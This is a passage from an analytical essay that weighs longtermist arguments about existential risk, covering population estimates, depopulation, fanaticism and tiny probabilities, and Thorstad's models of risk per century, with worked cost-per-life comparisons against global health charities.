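Lives are a crude unit for this comparison. If extinction would cost each of us about 40 years, as Bostrom estimates, $12,500 per life is about $310 per year of life. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) puts the best global health work at about $100 per year, so the gap is a little wider in years than in lives. Nearly all of the 10^14 people have also not been born, so the money would allow them to exist. The price of $1 per life should impress only someone who thinks that adding a happy life is about as good as saving one.

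The 0.001 percentage points are also a guess. Greaves and MacAskill get the figure by assuming at least a 0.1 per cent chance this century of an AI-driven catastrophe as bad as extinction, and estimating that $1 billion of well-chosen research and policy work would avert it in at least 1 per cent of the cases where it would otherwise happen. They can support the first assumption with surveys, including one in which the median AI researcher put the chance at 5 per cent. They have no comparable support for the 1 per cent estimate, and they acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on how cost-effective such work is.

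If the true cut is smaller, every price rises in proportion:

| Lives at stake | Cut of 0.001 percentage points | A thousand times smaller | A million times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (alive now) | $12,500 | $12.5 million | $12.5 billion |
| 10^14 | $1 | $1,000 | $1 million |
| 10^16 | 1 cent | $10 | $10,000 |
| 10^24 | Far below 1 cent | Far below 1 cent | About a hundredth of a cent |

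The smaller cuts are plausible, since two other examples in the same paper imply cuts of roughly these sizes. In one, about pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill take the chance that a pandemic wipes out humanity in the next hundred years as 1 in 22,000, and assume that spending $250 billion on healthcare systems would reduce it by 1%. The reduction in risk per billion dollars is about 5,500 times smaller than in the AI example. With 10^14 lives at stake, saving one costs about $5,500, the same as GiveWell's current figure for nets. But published estimates of the chance range from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50, which would make the cost per life about $150,000 and $12.50 respectively.

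The other example concerns asteroids more than ten kilometres across. The chance that one hits the Earth in the next century is about 1 in 150 million. Greaves and MacAskill assume that an impact would have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that advance warning would lower that chance by a twentieth. Finding the asteroids not yet found might cost $1.2 billion, or over $3 million per life on the restricted estimate. NASA's earlier Spaceguard Survey found most of the large asteroids near the Earth for $71 million, or about $2,000 per life on the same estimate.

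If we leave out both technologies, the AI example is the only one of their current opportunities that clearly does better than nets, and it has the least evidence behind it. A critic who distrusts speculative technology may well distrust this example too, because it concerns machines far more capable than any that existed in 2021. The claim that the restricted estimate is enough therefore seems weaker than it first appears. It may be true, but anyone defending it has to argue about how much good the money would do, because the size of 10^14 isn't enough on its own.

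GiveWell's figures are uncertain as well. Trials found that vitamin A supplements cut child deaths by 19 per cent on average, but GiveWell now expects between 1 and 11 per cent in the places it has studied. At the bottom of that range, the effect would be nineteen times smaller than in the trials. Researchers arrived at this correction by collecting better data on deaths, but nobody can run a trial on human extinction, so a guess about extinction risk could be wrong by a factor of a million without anyone finding out.

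### Will there be that many people?

Bostrom says that his argument does not require the larger totals, because even on his Earth-only figure of 10^16 lives, cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth a hundred million lives. At $5,000 per life, that cut would be worth $500 billion. It would be worth $5 billion if 10^14 lives were at stake, and $400,000 if only people now alive counted.

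Thorstad doubts that there will be a billion people on Earth for a billion years, as the Earth-only figure assumes. Other hazards might end humanity long before then, and even if they didn't, the population might not stay that large.

Thorstad objects that Bostrom, Newberry and others estimate how many people *could* live, whereas demographers estimate how many *will*. For most of history the two numbers were close, because people had about as many children as they could feed, and the population grew whenever the food supply did. They have diverged since industrialisation. We could support more people than we do, but the average number of children per woman has fallen from over five in 1965 to about 2.3. The Fields Institute's *How Many People Can the Earth Support?* counts more than 60 published estimates of the planet's capacity, from under one billion people to over a trillion. Even a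 perfect estimate of capacity would be little help in predicting how many children people will want.

A population needs about 2.05 children per woman to replace itself. The economists Geruso and Spears (2023), in *With a Whimper*, point out that two-thirds of people already live in countries below that level. They follow the United Nations projection to 2100 and then suppose that every country moves to 1.66 children per woman, the American rate in 2020. Fewer than 30 billion more people would then ever be born. Since about 120 billion have been born so far, about four-fifths of all the people who will ever live would already have been born. Annual births would fall from about 140 million in 2022 to 20 million by 2350.

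A short calculation explains why the total is so small. At 1.66 children per woman, each generation is about 81 per cent as large as the one before (1.66 ÷ 2.05). If 4.2 billion people are born in the first generation, 3.4 billion are born in the second, 2.8 billion in the third, and so on. The whole series adds up to

4.2 billion ÷ (1 − 0.81) ≈ 22 billion

Geruso and Spears get a somewhat larger figure because the fall is more gradual in their projection. The exact fertility rate makes little difference. They still find only about 30 billion future births at 1.8 children per woman, the current rate in South America, and about 20 billion at South Korea's rate of about 1.0.

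If we reduce the number of lives in the example from 10^14 to 30 billion, a factor of more than 3,000, the price rises from $1 to about $3,300. This is slightly better than GiveWell's top charities, but it would be worse if the cut in risk were only half as large as we assumed. So depopulation could remove most of the case that remained after we set both technologies aside.

But 30 billion is a projection from one assumption about fertility, and an expected value has to include the other possibilities. Geruso and Spears cite a forecast that gives a 90 per cent chance that global fertility will stay below replacement until 2300, and so a 10 per cent chance that it won't. Suppose that only one in ten of those cases leads to a steady population of ten billion for a million years. That gives a 1 per cent chance of 10^14 lives, which adds 10^12 to the expected number, over thirty times as many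 as the projection. The cost is then about $100 per life.

A smaller population would also be enough if it stopped shrinking. If the population levelled off at 500 million and lasted a million years, there would be 5 × 10^12 future lives, at about $20 each. The population's lowest point matters much less than whether the decline ends.

It is hard to say whether fertility will recover. Geruso's *Depopulation and longtermism* (2025), an outline of the published version of the chapter, says we should not expect any force to bring fertility back to two children automatically. This is also a difficulty for Newberry's steady ten billion. Ten billion people would die out in about 70,000 years if fertility stayed just 1 per cent below replacement, and would run out of room if it stayed 1 per cent above. For the population to stay roughly level for a million years, people would need to have more children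 when there are few of them and fewer when there are many, and nobody has shown that they would.

Some people expect groups with large families to eventually make up most of the population. Suppose one person in a thousand belongs to a community with three children per woman, nobody ever leaves it, and everyone else has 1.66 children per woman. After about 350 years, the community would make up half of a world population of 1.4 billion, which would be rising again. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling fast even in the groups where it is highest, and that children often don't share their parents' views about family size. The second point is strong, because the community in this example would stop growing if a third of each generation left.

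He is also sceptical that technology will make people want more children. Washing machines, disposable nappies and fertility treatment have all made parenthood easier, and in many countries working hours have nearly halved, yet birth rates fell throughout. In *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, Karpf makes the opposite complaint about a popular book by Spears and Geruso. He thinks they dismiss the possibility that later generations will want different things, and calls the result "sloppy futurism".

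Karpf's criticism seems too harsh for the chapter, in which Geruso and Spears say they won't rule out a reversal and call it silly to follow their projection down forever. But it does apply to anyone who uses the 30 billion as a forecast. Holding fertility constant for several centuries means guessing what people not yet born will want, and demographers have no more evidence about that than Bostrom has about what people who might settle other stars would want. The projection is most useful for showing that a large population is not the default, and that the figures of 10^14 and 10^16 need separate arguments.

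Thorstad takes the projected depopulation as a reason to think that less is at stake in preventing extinction, but Geruso and Spears see it as a danger in its own right. They worry about it because a few hundred million people might be unable to maintain a complex economy, and a disaster that a larger population could survive might wipe them out. They admit that no government has a proven way to raise birth rates for long, so for now they call for research.

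The problem is harder to escape without software minds. A program doesn't need a willing parent or twenty years to grow up, so a population of software minds could grow very fast if someone wanted it to and could pay for the computers. Thorstad leaves them out of his calculations, partly because their population might change in quite different ways.

Space settlement would help less, since biological settlers would still have to choose to have children. Thorstad shows this with a model by Tarsney in which humanity expands at a tenth of the speed of light. If settlers instead spend a thousand years filling each planet before anyone wants to move on, and the next star is five light-years away, the frontier moves at about half a per cent of the speed of light. That is twenty times slower, so at any given date people have reached roughly 8,000 times fewer stars. But they could still cross the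 Milky Way in about 20 million years, a tiny fraction of the ten trillion years for which Newberry thinks stars will go on forming. The slower pace greatly reduces the expected number of lives if humanity is likely to die out along the way, but hardly at all if it isn't.

### Which conclusions need the larger numbers?

We can work out how many lives have to be at stake for work on extinction to do better than GiveWell's charities. If a project costs C and lowers the probability of extinction by Δp, and g is the cost of saving a life in some other way, the project is the better purchase when the number of lives is greater than

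N = C / (Δp × g)

If C is $1 billion, g is $5,000 and the cut in risk is 0.001 percentage points, N is 20 billion, which is more than the number of people now alive but less than the number of future births in the depopulation projection. If the cut is a thousand times smaller, N is 20 trillion, and a one-in-five chance of Earth staying populous for a million years is enough. If the cut is a million times smaller, N is 2 × 10^16, twice Bostrom's total for a billion years on Earth. A population of ten billion lasting a billion years would still be enough, but most people who accept a cut that small will need space settlement or software minds to justify the spending.

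A donor therefore doesn't need to assume either technology when there is good evidence that a project would meaningfully reduce the risk. The larger totals matter most for projects whose effect on the risk would be very small or is unknown. Unfortunately, this includes a lot of work on existential risk.

The totals also affect how much society should spend. People usually fund the most cost-effective opportunities first, so each further billion tends to achieve less. On the restricted estimate, the original asteroid survey was worth funding but its continuation is not. With 10^18 lives at stake, the continuation would also be worth funding, at about $330 per life. With 10^24, it would cost a small fraction of a cent per life, and society should probably fund even far less promising projects before buying any bed nets.

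In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish a minimal longtermism, which they think the standard arguments establish, from a more expansive view, and they don't decide between them. The Earth-only totals give reasonable support to a minimal version, on which some work for the far future is the best use of the next dollar. Very large spending is much harder to defend without the larger totals that depend on these technologies. Greaves and MacAskill are unsure whether their conclusion would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best longtermist projects.

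Parfit's claim that the last one per cent of deaths would make the greater difference depends on neither technology, but it does assume that the survivors of a war that killed 99 per cent of people would rebuild the population. If fertility instead stayed below replacement permanently, the number of future births would be proportional to the number of survivors. The war would then remove 99 per cent of future births, and killing the remaining one per cent of people would make the smaller difference. Thorstad cites work in this direction by Alexandrie and Eden, who argue that wars and famines in the coming decades might reduce the number of future lives by between a tenth and a hundredth as much as extinction would. A donor who believed this would have a reason to prevent ordinary wars as well as the worst ones. But the survivors of a 99 per cent war might live more like their farming ancestors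 and have large families again. The population could then recover within a few centuries, and Parfit would be right even if nobody ever left the Earth.

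## Is a small probability of a vast future enough?

When critics doubt that people will ever settle space or build software minds, defenders usually reply that nobody can be sure they won't. If the future might hold 10^52 lives, a 1 per cent chance of that future gives 10^50 expected lives, and a one-in-a-billion chance gives 10^43. Both figures far exceed any estimate for Earth alone. By this reasoning, critics would have to be nearly certain that the technologies will never work, which is hard to justify.

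### Bostrom's one per cent

Bostrom made the calculation behind this reply in 2013. He gave the estimate of 10^52 lives (10^54 subjective life-years) a 1 per cent chance of being right, and then imagined an action that cuts existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10^-2 and a billionth is 10^-9, so the cut is 10^-20. He concluded that this is worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10^11 × 10^9, or 10^20 lives. But his inputs give

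10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives

The published result is too small by a factor of ten billion. Confusing lives with life-years can't explain the error, since life-years would give 10^32. The error understates Bostrom's case, so his conclusion still holds. But it is odd that an error this large makes no practical difference to the argument. Even if we lowered the 1 per cent to one in 10^23, the same cut in risk would still be worth a billion lives.

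The calculation multiplies two probabilities, and the standard reply defends only the 1 per cent chance of a vast future. That chance is not especially small, but the cut in risk is tiny, at 10^-20. Together they give a probability of 10^-22 that the action prevents a catastrophe and 10^52 people then live because of it.

If the action instead cut the risk by 0.001 percentage points, which is Greaves and MacAskill's guess for $1 billion of work on AI, the combined probability would be 10^-7. That is roughly the risk of a fatal crash on a ten-mile drive in the United States, and people wear seat belts on such drives. A donor can therefore take a 1 per cent chance of a vast future seriously without relying on minute probabilities, provided the work reduces the risk by that much.

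### Pascal's mugging

Fanaticism means letting a tiny probability of an enormous value outweigh any likely, moderate good. Bostrom himself wrote one of the best-known arguments against it, a short 2009 dialogue called "Pascal's Mugging". The title refers to Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it sensible to bet on God. In the philosopher Petra Kosonen's retelling in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, a stranger promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days if you hand over some money.

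Suppose you think there is a one in ten quadrillion chance that the mugger is telling the truth. His offer of 10^18 happy days then has an expected value of 10^18 × 10^-16 = 100 happy days, which is more than most people could buy with the money in their wallets. If you think the chance is smaller, he can promise enough extra days to make up for it.

One way to resist the mugger is to believe him less as he promises more. He has no evidence, and he chooses the number after hearing your doubts. If your trust falls at least as fast as his promise grows, he gains nothing by raising it. This reply doesn't work as well against Bostrom's totals. Astronomers weren't trying to support his argument when they counted the stars, and whether a computer can have experiences doesn't depend on how many computers people might build. Someone who thinks one software mind would have a 10 per cent chance of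 being conscious has no obvious reason to lower that figure when the number of minds rises to 10^52.

### The devil's deals

Refusing to be fanatical would let us turn down the mugger's offer, but *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that refusing creates problems of its own. In the paper's example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years and works with probability 0.999, then for one that is good for a hundred years and works with probability 0.999^2, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only a tenth of one per cent, so each looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

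The last ticket works with a probability of about 2 × 10^-22, only twice the combined probability in Bostrom's calculation.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unwelcome features. Under a reckless theory, one should give up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something good enough. Under a timid theory, one may turn down an arbitrarily large increase in a prize to avoid a tiny fall in the probability of winning it. Under the remaining theories, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

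The total view, combined with expected value, is reckless about creating good lives. The simplest way to be timid instead is to put an upper limit on total value. A limit has some appeal for one person's extra years of life, since the ten-thousandth year might add little to the first 9,999. It is less plausible for separate people, because the last person to be born gets as much out of life as the first. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a limit on how bad things can be, since further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad.

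A limit also makes decisions depend on events nobody can affect. If each extra good life adds less value the more good lives there have already been, a donor choosing between mosquito nets and AI safety might need to know how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt.

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) develops this point, which comes from Parfit, as part of a case for accepting fanaticism. Wilkinson begins with a choice between two ways to donate $2,000. One charity would certainly prevent one death from malaria. The other studies how to run computations on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future of the universe. The donation has a minute chance of making this research succeed and so bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence as software minds. The research has the higher expected value, even if the chance is one in 10^100 and the money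 could otherwise save a billion people.

Most people find this absurd. Wilkinson replies that we have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. He also thinks that rejecting fanaticism has stranger consequences than accepting it, including that we must sometimes decline to rank one option above another even when we know we would do so if we learned more.

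The experiments weaken the intuition that fanaticism is absurd, but they also weaken the opposing intuitions. Each of the devil's deals feels attractive partly because a fall of a tenth of one per cent seems like nothing, and people who ignore small risks are likely to feel that way whether or not they should.

Relying on fanaticism also creates a problem for people who want to reduce existential risk. Barrett points out in *In Defence of Moderation* that, on modest assumptions, fanaticism implies that any chance of infinite value is better than any finite good. A consistent fanatic would therefore have to rank the 10^52 lives below any project that even slightly raises the chance of producing infinitely many. Barrett thinks it would be suspiciously convenient if the chances of infinite value always cancelled out exactly. Beckstead and Thomas are less sure how much difference this makes in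 ordinary situations.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel draws a different lesson from the devil's deals. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), he argues that we can set decision theory aside when it leads to bad results, since people did without it for almost all of history. This seems reasonable for someone on their deathbed. It is harder to set the theory aside for a donor whose only reason for choosing safety work over malaria treatment was a calculation that used a figure of 10^52. If decision theory fails when values are huge, the donor needs another reason for that choice.

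In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao defends maximizing expected value by looking at many decisions together. He argues that nearly everyone would want us to choose the option with the highest expected value consistently over a long series of choices. This argument is persuasive for gambles that succeed once in a hundred tries. But with a probability of 10^-22, eight billion people who each took one such gamble every second would wait about 40,000 years, on average, for a success. The gambles also would not be independent, since there is only one human future to save.

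### Ignoring very small probabilities

Bradley Monton and several earlier writers, including d'Alembert and Buffon in the eighteenth century, proposed ignoring outcomes with small enough probabilities. With a threshold of one in a quadrillion (10^-15), we can ignore the mugger and Bostrom's 10^-22 but still count a project with a one-in-ten-million chance of making the difference.

Ignoring outcomes below a probability threshold is a problem because we can divide outcomes as finely as we like. Greaves and MacAskill's figure for extinction from a pandemic in the next hundred years is 1 in 22,000, which is above a threshold of one in a million, so it counts. But a century has 1,200 months, and the average chance in any one month is only about 1 in 26 million. Someone who lists the months separately would therefore ignore the whole danger. Barrington (2022) raises this problem in *Deontological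 decision theory* and adds that people who exclude improbable outcomes become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. They also stop caring how bad the excluded outcome would be.

A better method is to rank outcomes from worst to best and ignore the extremes at each end, up to a fixed threshold of total probability. Dividing the outcomes more finely makes no difference, because the threshold applies to their total probability. But Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise method of this kind either produces verdicts much like the fanatical ones or leads people to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Letting the threshold vary with the situation doesn't avoid this dilemma.

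Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that longtermism would survive even if we did ignore tiny probabilities. She opposes the argument that existential catastrophes are too improbable to count. According to a summary on the EA Forum, she thinks it is unclear what the simple version of the rule implies about this. That may be because the answer depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes, as it does in the example of the months. Most published estimates of the total risk are also not tiny. Bostrom reported in 2013 that people who had studied the question typically put the risk at 10 to 20 per cent this century, though he said these estimates relied heavily on subjective judgement.

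A critic can reply that the relevant probability is the chance that a particular donor makes a difference, but this runs into the same problem of division. Suppose a $1 million project lowers the risk by one in a hundred trillion (10^-14), and the threshold is again 10^-15. One donor who pays for the whole project has to count the effect. If a thousand people give $1,000 each, each is responsible for a reduction of only 10^-17 and may ignore it, although together they achieve the same result. A rule about tiny probabilities would at least have to apply to groups as well as individuals, and it is not obvious which groups.

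### Tarsney's two futures

How far the case relies on tiny probabilities is partly an empirical question. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney tries to answer it by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. The first is public health, where the money buys 10,000 years of healthy life, a figure he based on GiveWell's 2021 estimates. The second is preventing existential catastrophe, where the money slightly raises the probability that an intelligent civilisation still exists in a thousand years.

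He deliberately picks a very low number for that increase. He assumes that if all of humanity worked only on reducing existential risk for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of survival by at least one percentage point. That would take about 10^16 hours of work. A million dollars pays for about 20,000 hours, or two trillionths of the total, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10^-14.

Later events can cancel this benefit. Another catastrophe might destroy the civilisation. Or, if humanity had died out, a new intelligent species might evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere and take its place. After either kind of event, it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first thousand years. If such events happen at an average rate of r per year, the probability that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt).

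In Tarsney's steady-state model, humanity stays on Earth and produces six billion years of healthy life annually, about as much as today, for up to 500 million years. The $1 million is then worth 2 × 10^-14 × 6 × 10^9 = 0.00012 healthy years for each year that the benefit lasts. On average it lasts about 1/r years. To beat public health, the spending needs

0.00012 / r > 10,000

so r must be below about 0.000000012, or one cancelling event every 83 million years. Tarsney calls this extremely demanding, since the chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth might exceed it even if there were no other dangers.

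In his interstellar-growth model, settlement begins in a thousand years and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. Each star supports 300 million people on average. The number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, at least until people have filled the Milky Way. Adding up cubic growth against the chance of a cancelling event gives a total proportional to 1/r^4, because

∫ t^3 e^(−rt) dt = 6 / r^4

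when we add up over all future time. While this growth lasts, making cancelling events ten times rarer makes the spending ten thousand times more valuable. It now beats public health if r is below 0.000135, or one event every 7,400 years.

| Average time between cancelling events | Value if humanity stays on Earth (public health = 1) | Value with interstellar settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.0003 |
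| 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

Settlement therefore makes an enormous difference, even if all future people are biological and there are no software minds. In the 100,000-year row, about 99 per cent of the value with settlement comes within the first million years, so the result doesn't depend on a forecast for the next ten billion years.

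The Earth-only figures are poor largely because Tarsney assumes the spending reduces risk so little. On Greaves and MacAskill's guess about AI, $1 million lowers the risk by 10^-8, half a million times more than he assumes. If $1 million also raised the chance of surviving a thousand years by that much, the spending would beat public health on Earth alone as long as cancelling events happened less often than about once every 170 years. Tarsney reaches the same threshold by assuming a risk reduction of 10^-10 and a future in which the Solar System holds a hundred times as much value as today. So a critic who rejects space settlement can't rely on the steady-state model alone, and also has to dispute how much the spending would reduce risk.

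### How much rests on improbable assumptions?

Nobody knows which model is right, so Tarsney next considers what happens if we give both some credence. He sets minimum credences that he thinks any reasonable person should accept. These are one in a thousand for interstellar settlement; one in a thousand, if settlement happens, for cancelling events being as rare as one per million years; one in a hundred for expansion at 80 per cent of light speed; and one in a million for each star supporting as many software minds as Bostrom estimated.

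On the first two credences alone, the spending is at least 47 times as good in expectation as spending on public health. Faster expansion raises the multiple only to 48, but adding the one-in-a-million chance of software minds raises it to 160 billion. Nearly all of the expected value then comes from the assumption that Tarsney treats as by far the least likely.

He is uneasy about this. On the pessimistic assumptions, the advantage over public health could depend on events with a combined probability of 10^-18 or less. But if someone thinks that $1 million cuts the risk by 10^-7, and that settlement, software minds and a safe future are each more likely than not, they would be relying on a probability of perhaps 10^-8. Reasonable people can therefore disagree about whether the same donation is fanatical or fairly ordinary.

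Tarsney concludes that the case is robust if we are willing to maximise expected value whatever the probabilities. If we aren't, it may depend on empirical claims that are plausible but far from obvious. He has also developed a rule that sometimes permits people to ignore small probabilities, but less so when they are very uncertain how much value there is elsewhere in the universe. He thinks we are probably uncertain enough that the rule would still require us to put existential risk first when maximising expected value does, but he regards this as borderline.

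### Does a guess deserve any weight?

An anonymous reviewer of Tarsney's paper suggested that the probability of software minds on that scale might be as low as 10^-1000. At that probability, software minds would add nothing to the calculation, but the factor of 47 from biological settlement would remain. Tarsney thinks the reviewer was overconfident, but admits his own credences are partly subjective.

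Bostrom's work gives a good reason to agree with Tarsney. When an analysis gives something a tiny probability, the chance that the analysis contains a mistake may be much larger. Suppose a physicist calculates that a device has one chance in a trillion of working. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is flawed, and the device has a 1 in 100 chance of working if it is, the overall probability that the device works is about 1 in 100,000. Nobody understands consciousness well enough to justify giving software minds a probability as low as 10^-1000.

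This argument shows that our credence shouldn't be absurdly low, but not that it should be 1 per cent. The same reasoning puts the probability of the mugger's magic above 10^-1000, so we can't use it to decide which improbable futures deserve our money. Bostrom compares an unknown risk to a cave that might contain a hungry lion. We sensibly avoid the cave when we can't tell, but we already know that lions exist and sometimes live in caves. Physics gives some support of this kind to the possibility of space settlement. A respectable theory of mind supports the claim that a computer could have experiences, though no experiment does. A credence of 1 per cent or much higher seems defensible for each.

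The effect of a donation is different, because a guess about it can have the wrong sign. If someone has no evidence about what a project does to existential risk, it might raise the risk as easily as lower it. Suppose a donor thinks a project has a 10-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction and a 9-in-a-billion chance of causing it. The net reduction in risk is one in a billion, which gives a huge expected benefit when multiplied by 10^52. But if the chance of causing extinction is really 11 in a billion, the expected harm is as large as the benefit the donor hoped for. Bostrom accepts a version of this problem. He writes that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more for its indirect effect on existential risk than for the lives saved, and he doesn't say whether that effect would be good or bad.

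A larger future multiplies a project's possible harm by as much as its possible benefit, so the donor needs evidence about the project itself. An asteroid survey reduces the risk by very little, but it is fairly unlikely to increase it, because early warning gives people time to act. Research that makes AI systems safer but also speeds up their development could have a much larger effect, but it may be far harder to tell whether it would raise or lower the risk.

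## Does the case also need space settlement to make humanity safer?

In Newberry's estimate for Earth alone, ten billion people live here for a million years, or ten thousand centuries. At a constant risk of extinction, humanity would last that long on average only if the risk were about 1 in 10,000 per century. Many people who want to reduce existential risk think the risk is now far higher. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. To expect such a long future, people with this view need a reason to think the risk will fall, and space settlement is a common one. Someone who counts only lives on Earth may therefore still be relying on settlement to make humanity's future long.

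### If the risk stays the same

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad starts from a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century of human life has the same value v, every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing after extinction has any value. The chance of surviving two centuries is (1 − r)^2, the chance of surviving three is (1 − r)^3, and so on. The future is therefore worth

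v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth only four centuries of human life if the risk is 20 per cent per century, but nearly a thousand if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later centuries as they were. Our chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. If we survive, we get this century's value, v, and the future after it, v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The gain is

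f × r × v/r = f × v

Removing a given fraction of the risk is worth the same however high the risk r is, because a higher r means more danger to remove but a proportionally shorter future to save. Removing a tenth of the risk is worth a tenth of a century whether r is 20 per cent or 2 per cent, and removing all of it is worth one century. If we measure the cut in percentage points instead, a higher risk makes the work less valuable. Removing one percentage point is worth half a century when r is 2 per cent, but a twentieth of a century when r is 20 per cent.

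This is a problem for people who argue that we should do more about existential risk because the risk is so high, but it doesn't make the work worthless. Greaves and MacAskill guess that $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points. On that guess, if each century holds ten billion lives and the risk stays at 20 per cent, the work costs $2,000 per life, which is still less than saving a life with mosquito nets. At 1 per cent it costs $100, and it reaches the earlier figure of $1 only at 0.01 per cent. If $1 billion reduces the risk by a thousandth as much, the $2,000 becomes $2 million. Under Thorstad's result, work that clearly reduces the risk can still be worth funding, but a long future can no longer make up for a tiny effect.

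### If the danger passes

The usual response is the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if we survive the next few centuries. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that many worlds might go through such a period, in which a species discovers how to destroy itself and then either learns to control its inventions or dies out.

Suppose the risk is r for N centuries, starting with this one, and s in every century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

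f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first part is the benefit during the dangerous period, which is never more than f × v. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future. If the risk after the dangerous period is 0.01 per cent per century, a safe future is worth 9,999 centuries. If r is 20 per cent and we remove a tenth of it this century, our chance of surviving the century rises by two percentage points. If the danger lasts two centuries, we then have an 80 per cent chance of surviving the second, so the second part of the benefit is about 0.02 × 0.8 × 9,999, or 160 centuries. If it lasts twenty, our chance of surviving the remaining nineteen is only 1.4 per cent, and the second part falls to about three centuries.

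The table gives the value of the same cut in centuries of human life:

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3 | 0.1 |

(In one sentence of his draft, Thorstad pairs the 160 with a later risk of 0.1 per cent, but his formula gives 16 for that.)

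He compares this to a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, it makes sense to give up a great deal to survive it. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

Nobody knows how long the danger will last, although the table treats its length as known. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of the two-century case, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20 per cent, should value the cut at about 16 centuries, nearly all of which comes from the two-century case. A modest chance of a short time of perils can therefore support substantial spending, but the estimate of that chance needs evidence, just as Bostrom's 1 per cent did.

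### What growth changes

So far every century has had the same value. Later centuries might be worth more, because they contain more people or better lives. If the value rises by v each century, cutting the risk by a fraction f is worth f × v/r instead of f × v. Thorstad also considers value that grows with the square of time, and with its cube, as it might if people settled space in every direction at a steady speed. A 10 per cent cut is then worth:

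| Growth in value | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 0.2% per century |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 centuries | 0.1 centuries |
| Linear | 0.5 | 50 |
| Square of time | 4.5 | About 50,000 |
| Cube of time | 60.5 | About 75 million |

Growth helps most when the risk is already low. The figure of 60.5 also depends on expansion beginning at once. If expansion begins after ten centuries, each with a 20 per cent risk, the figure falls to about 6.6.

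Growth after a time of perils makes a much larger difference. Suppose the danger lasts twenty centuries, the later risk is 0.01 per cent a century, and each century after the danger is worth v more than the last. The same cut is then worth about 29,000 centuries, instead of three without growth. But after ten thousand centuries of this growth, each century would be worth ten thousand times as much as ours. Earth could hardly hold that many more people, so lives would have to become vastly better, or the growth would depend on space settlement or software minds after all.

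### One century or all of them

Bostrom claims that, even if we consider Earth alone, cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth a hundred million lives. This claim looks different when we consider the risk century by century. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2024) argues that calculations like this contain several mistakes. One is using cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at least once over a long period. If the risk per century is r, the cumulative risk over N centuries is 1 − (1 − r)^N.

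Bostrom's total assumes that humanity lasts a billion years, which is ten million centuries. To have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long, we would need to keep the risk below about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6), which is about a hundred-thousandth of 20 per cent. A reduction in risk that seems tiny over the whole period can therefore require an enormous reduction in each century, and later generations would have to make most of it. If our generation runs a one-in-ten risk, about a hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million.

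Bostrom could reply that he means a cut in this century's risk alone, which would make the cut as small as it sounds. But he then has to assume that the 10^16 lives will follow, and he can expect most of them only if the risk in later centuries stays below about one in ten million per century.

Background risk also weakens the case for working on a single hazard. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated what $250 billion of spending on biosecurity would achieve if it cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1 per cent. They assumed that, without such a catastrophe, ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years. In one of their three models, each year of life costs between $18 and $50. But a humanity that escapes a pandemic can still die out in some other way. If the total risk is 20 per cent per century, Thorstad calculates that each year of life costs $7,100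 to $20,000, even if the spending makes every future century safer from disease. If it helps only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health work costs about $100 per year of life.

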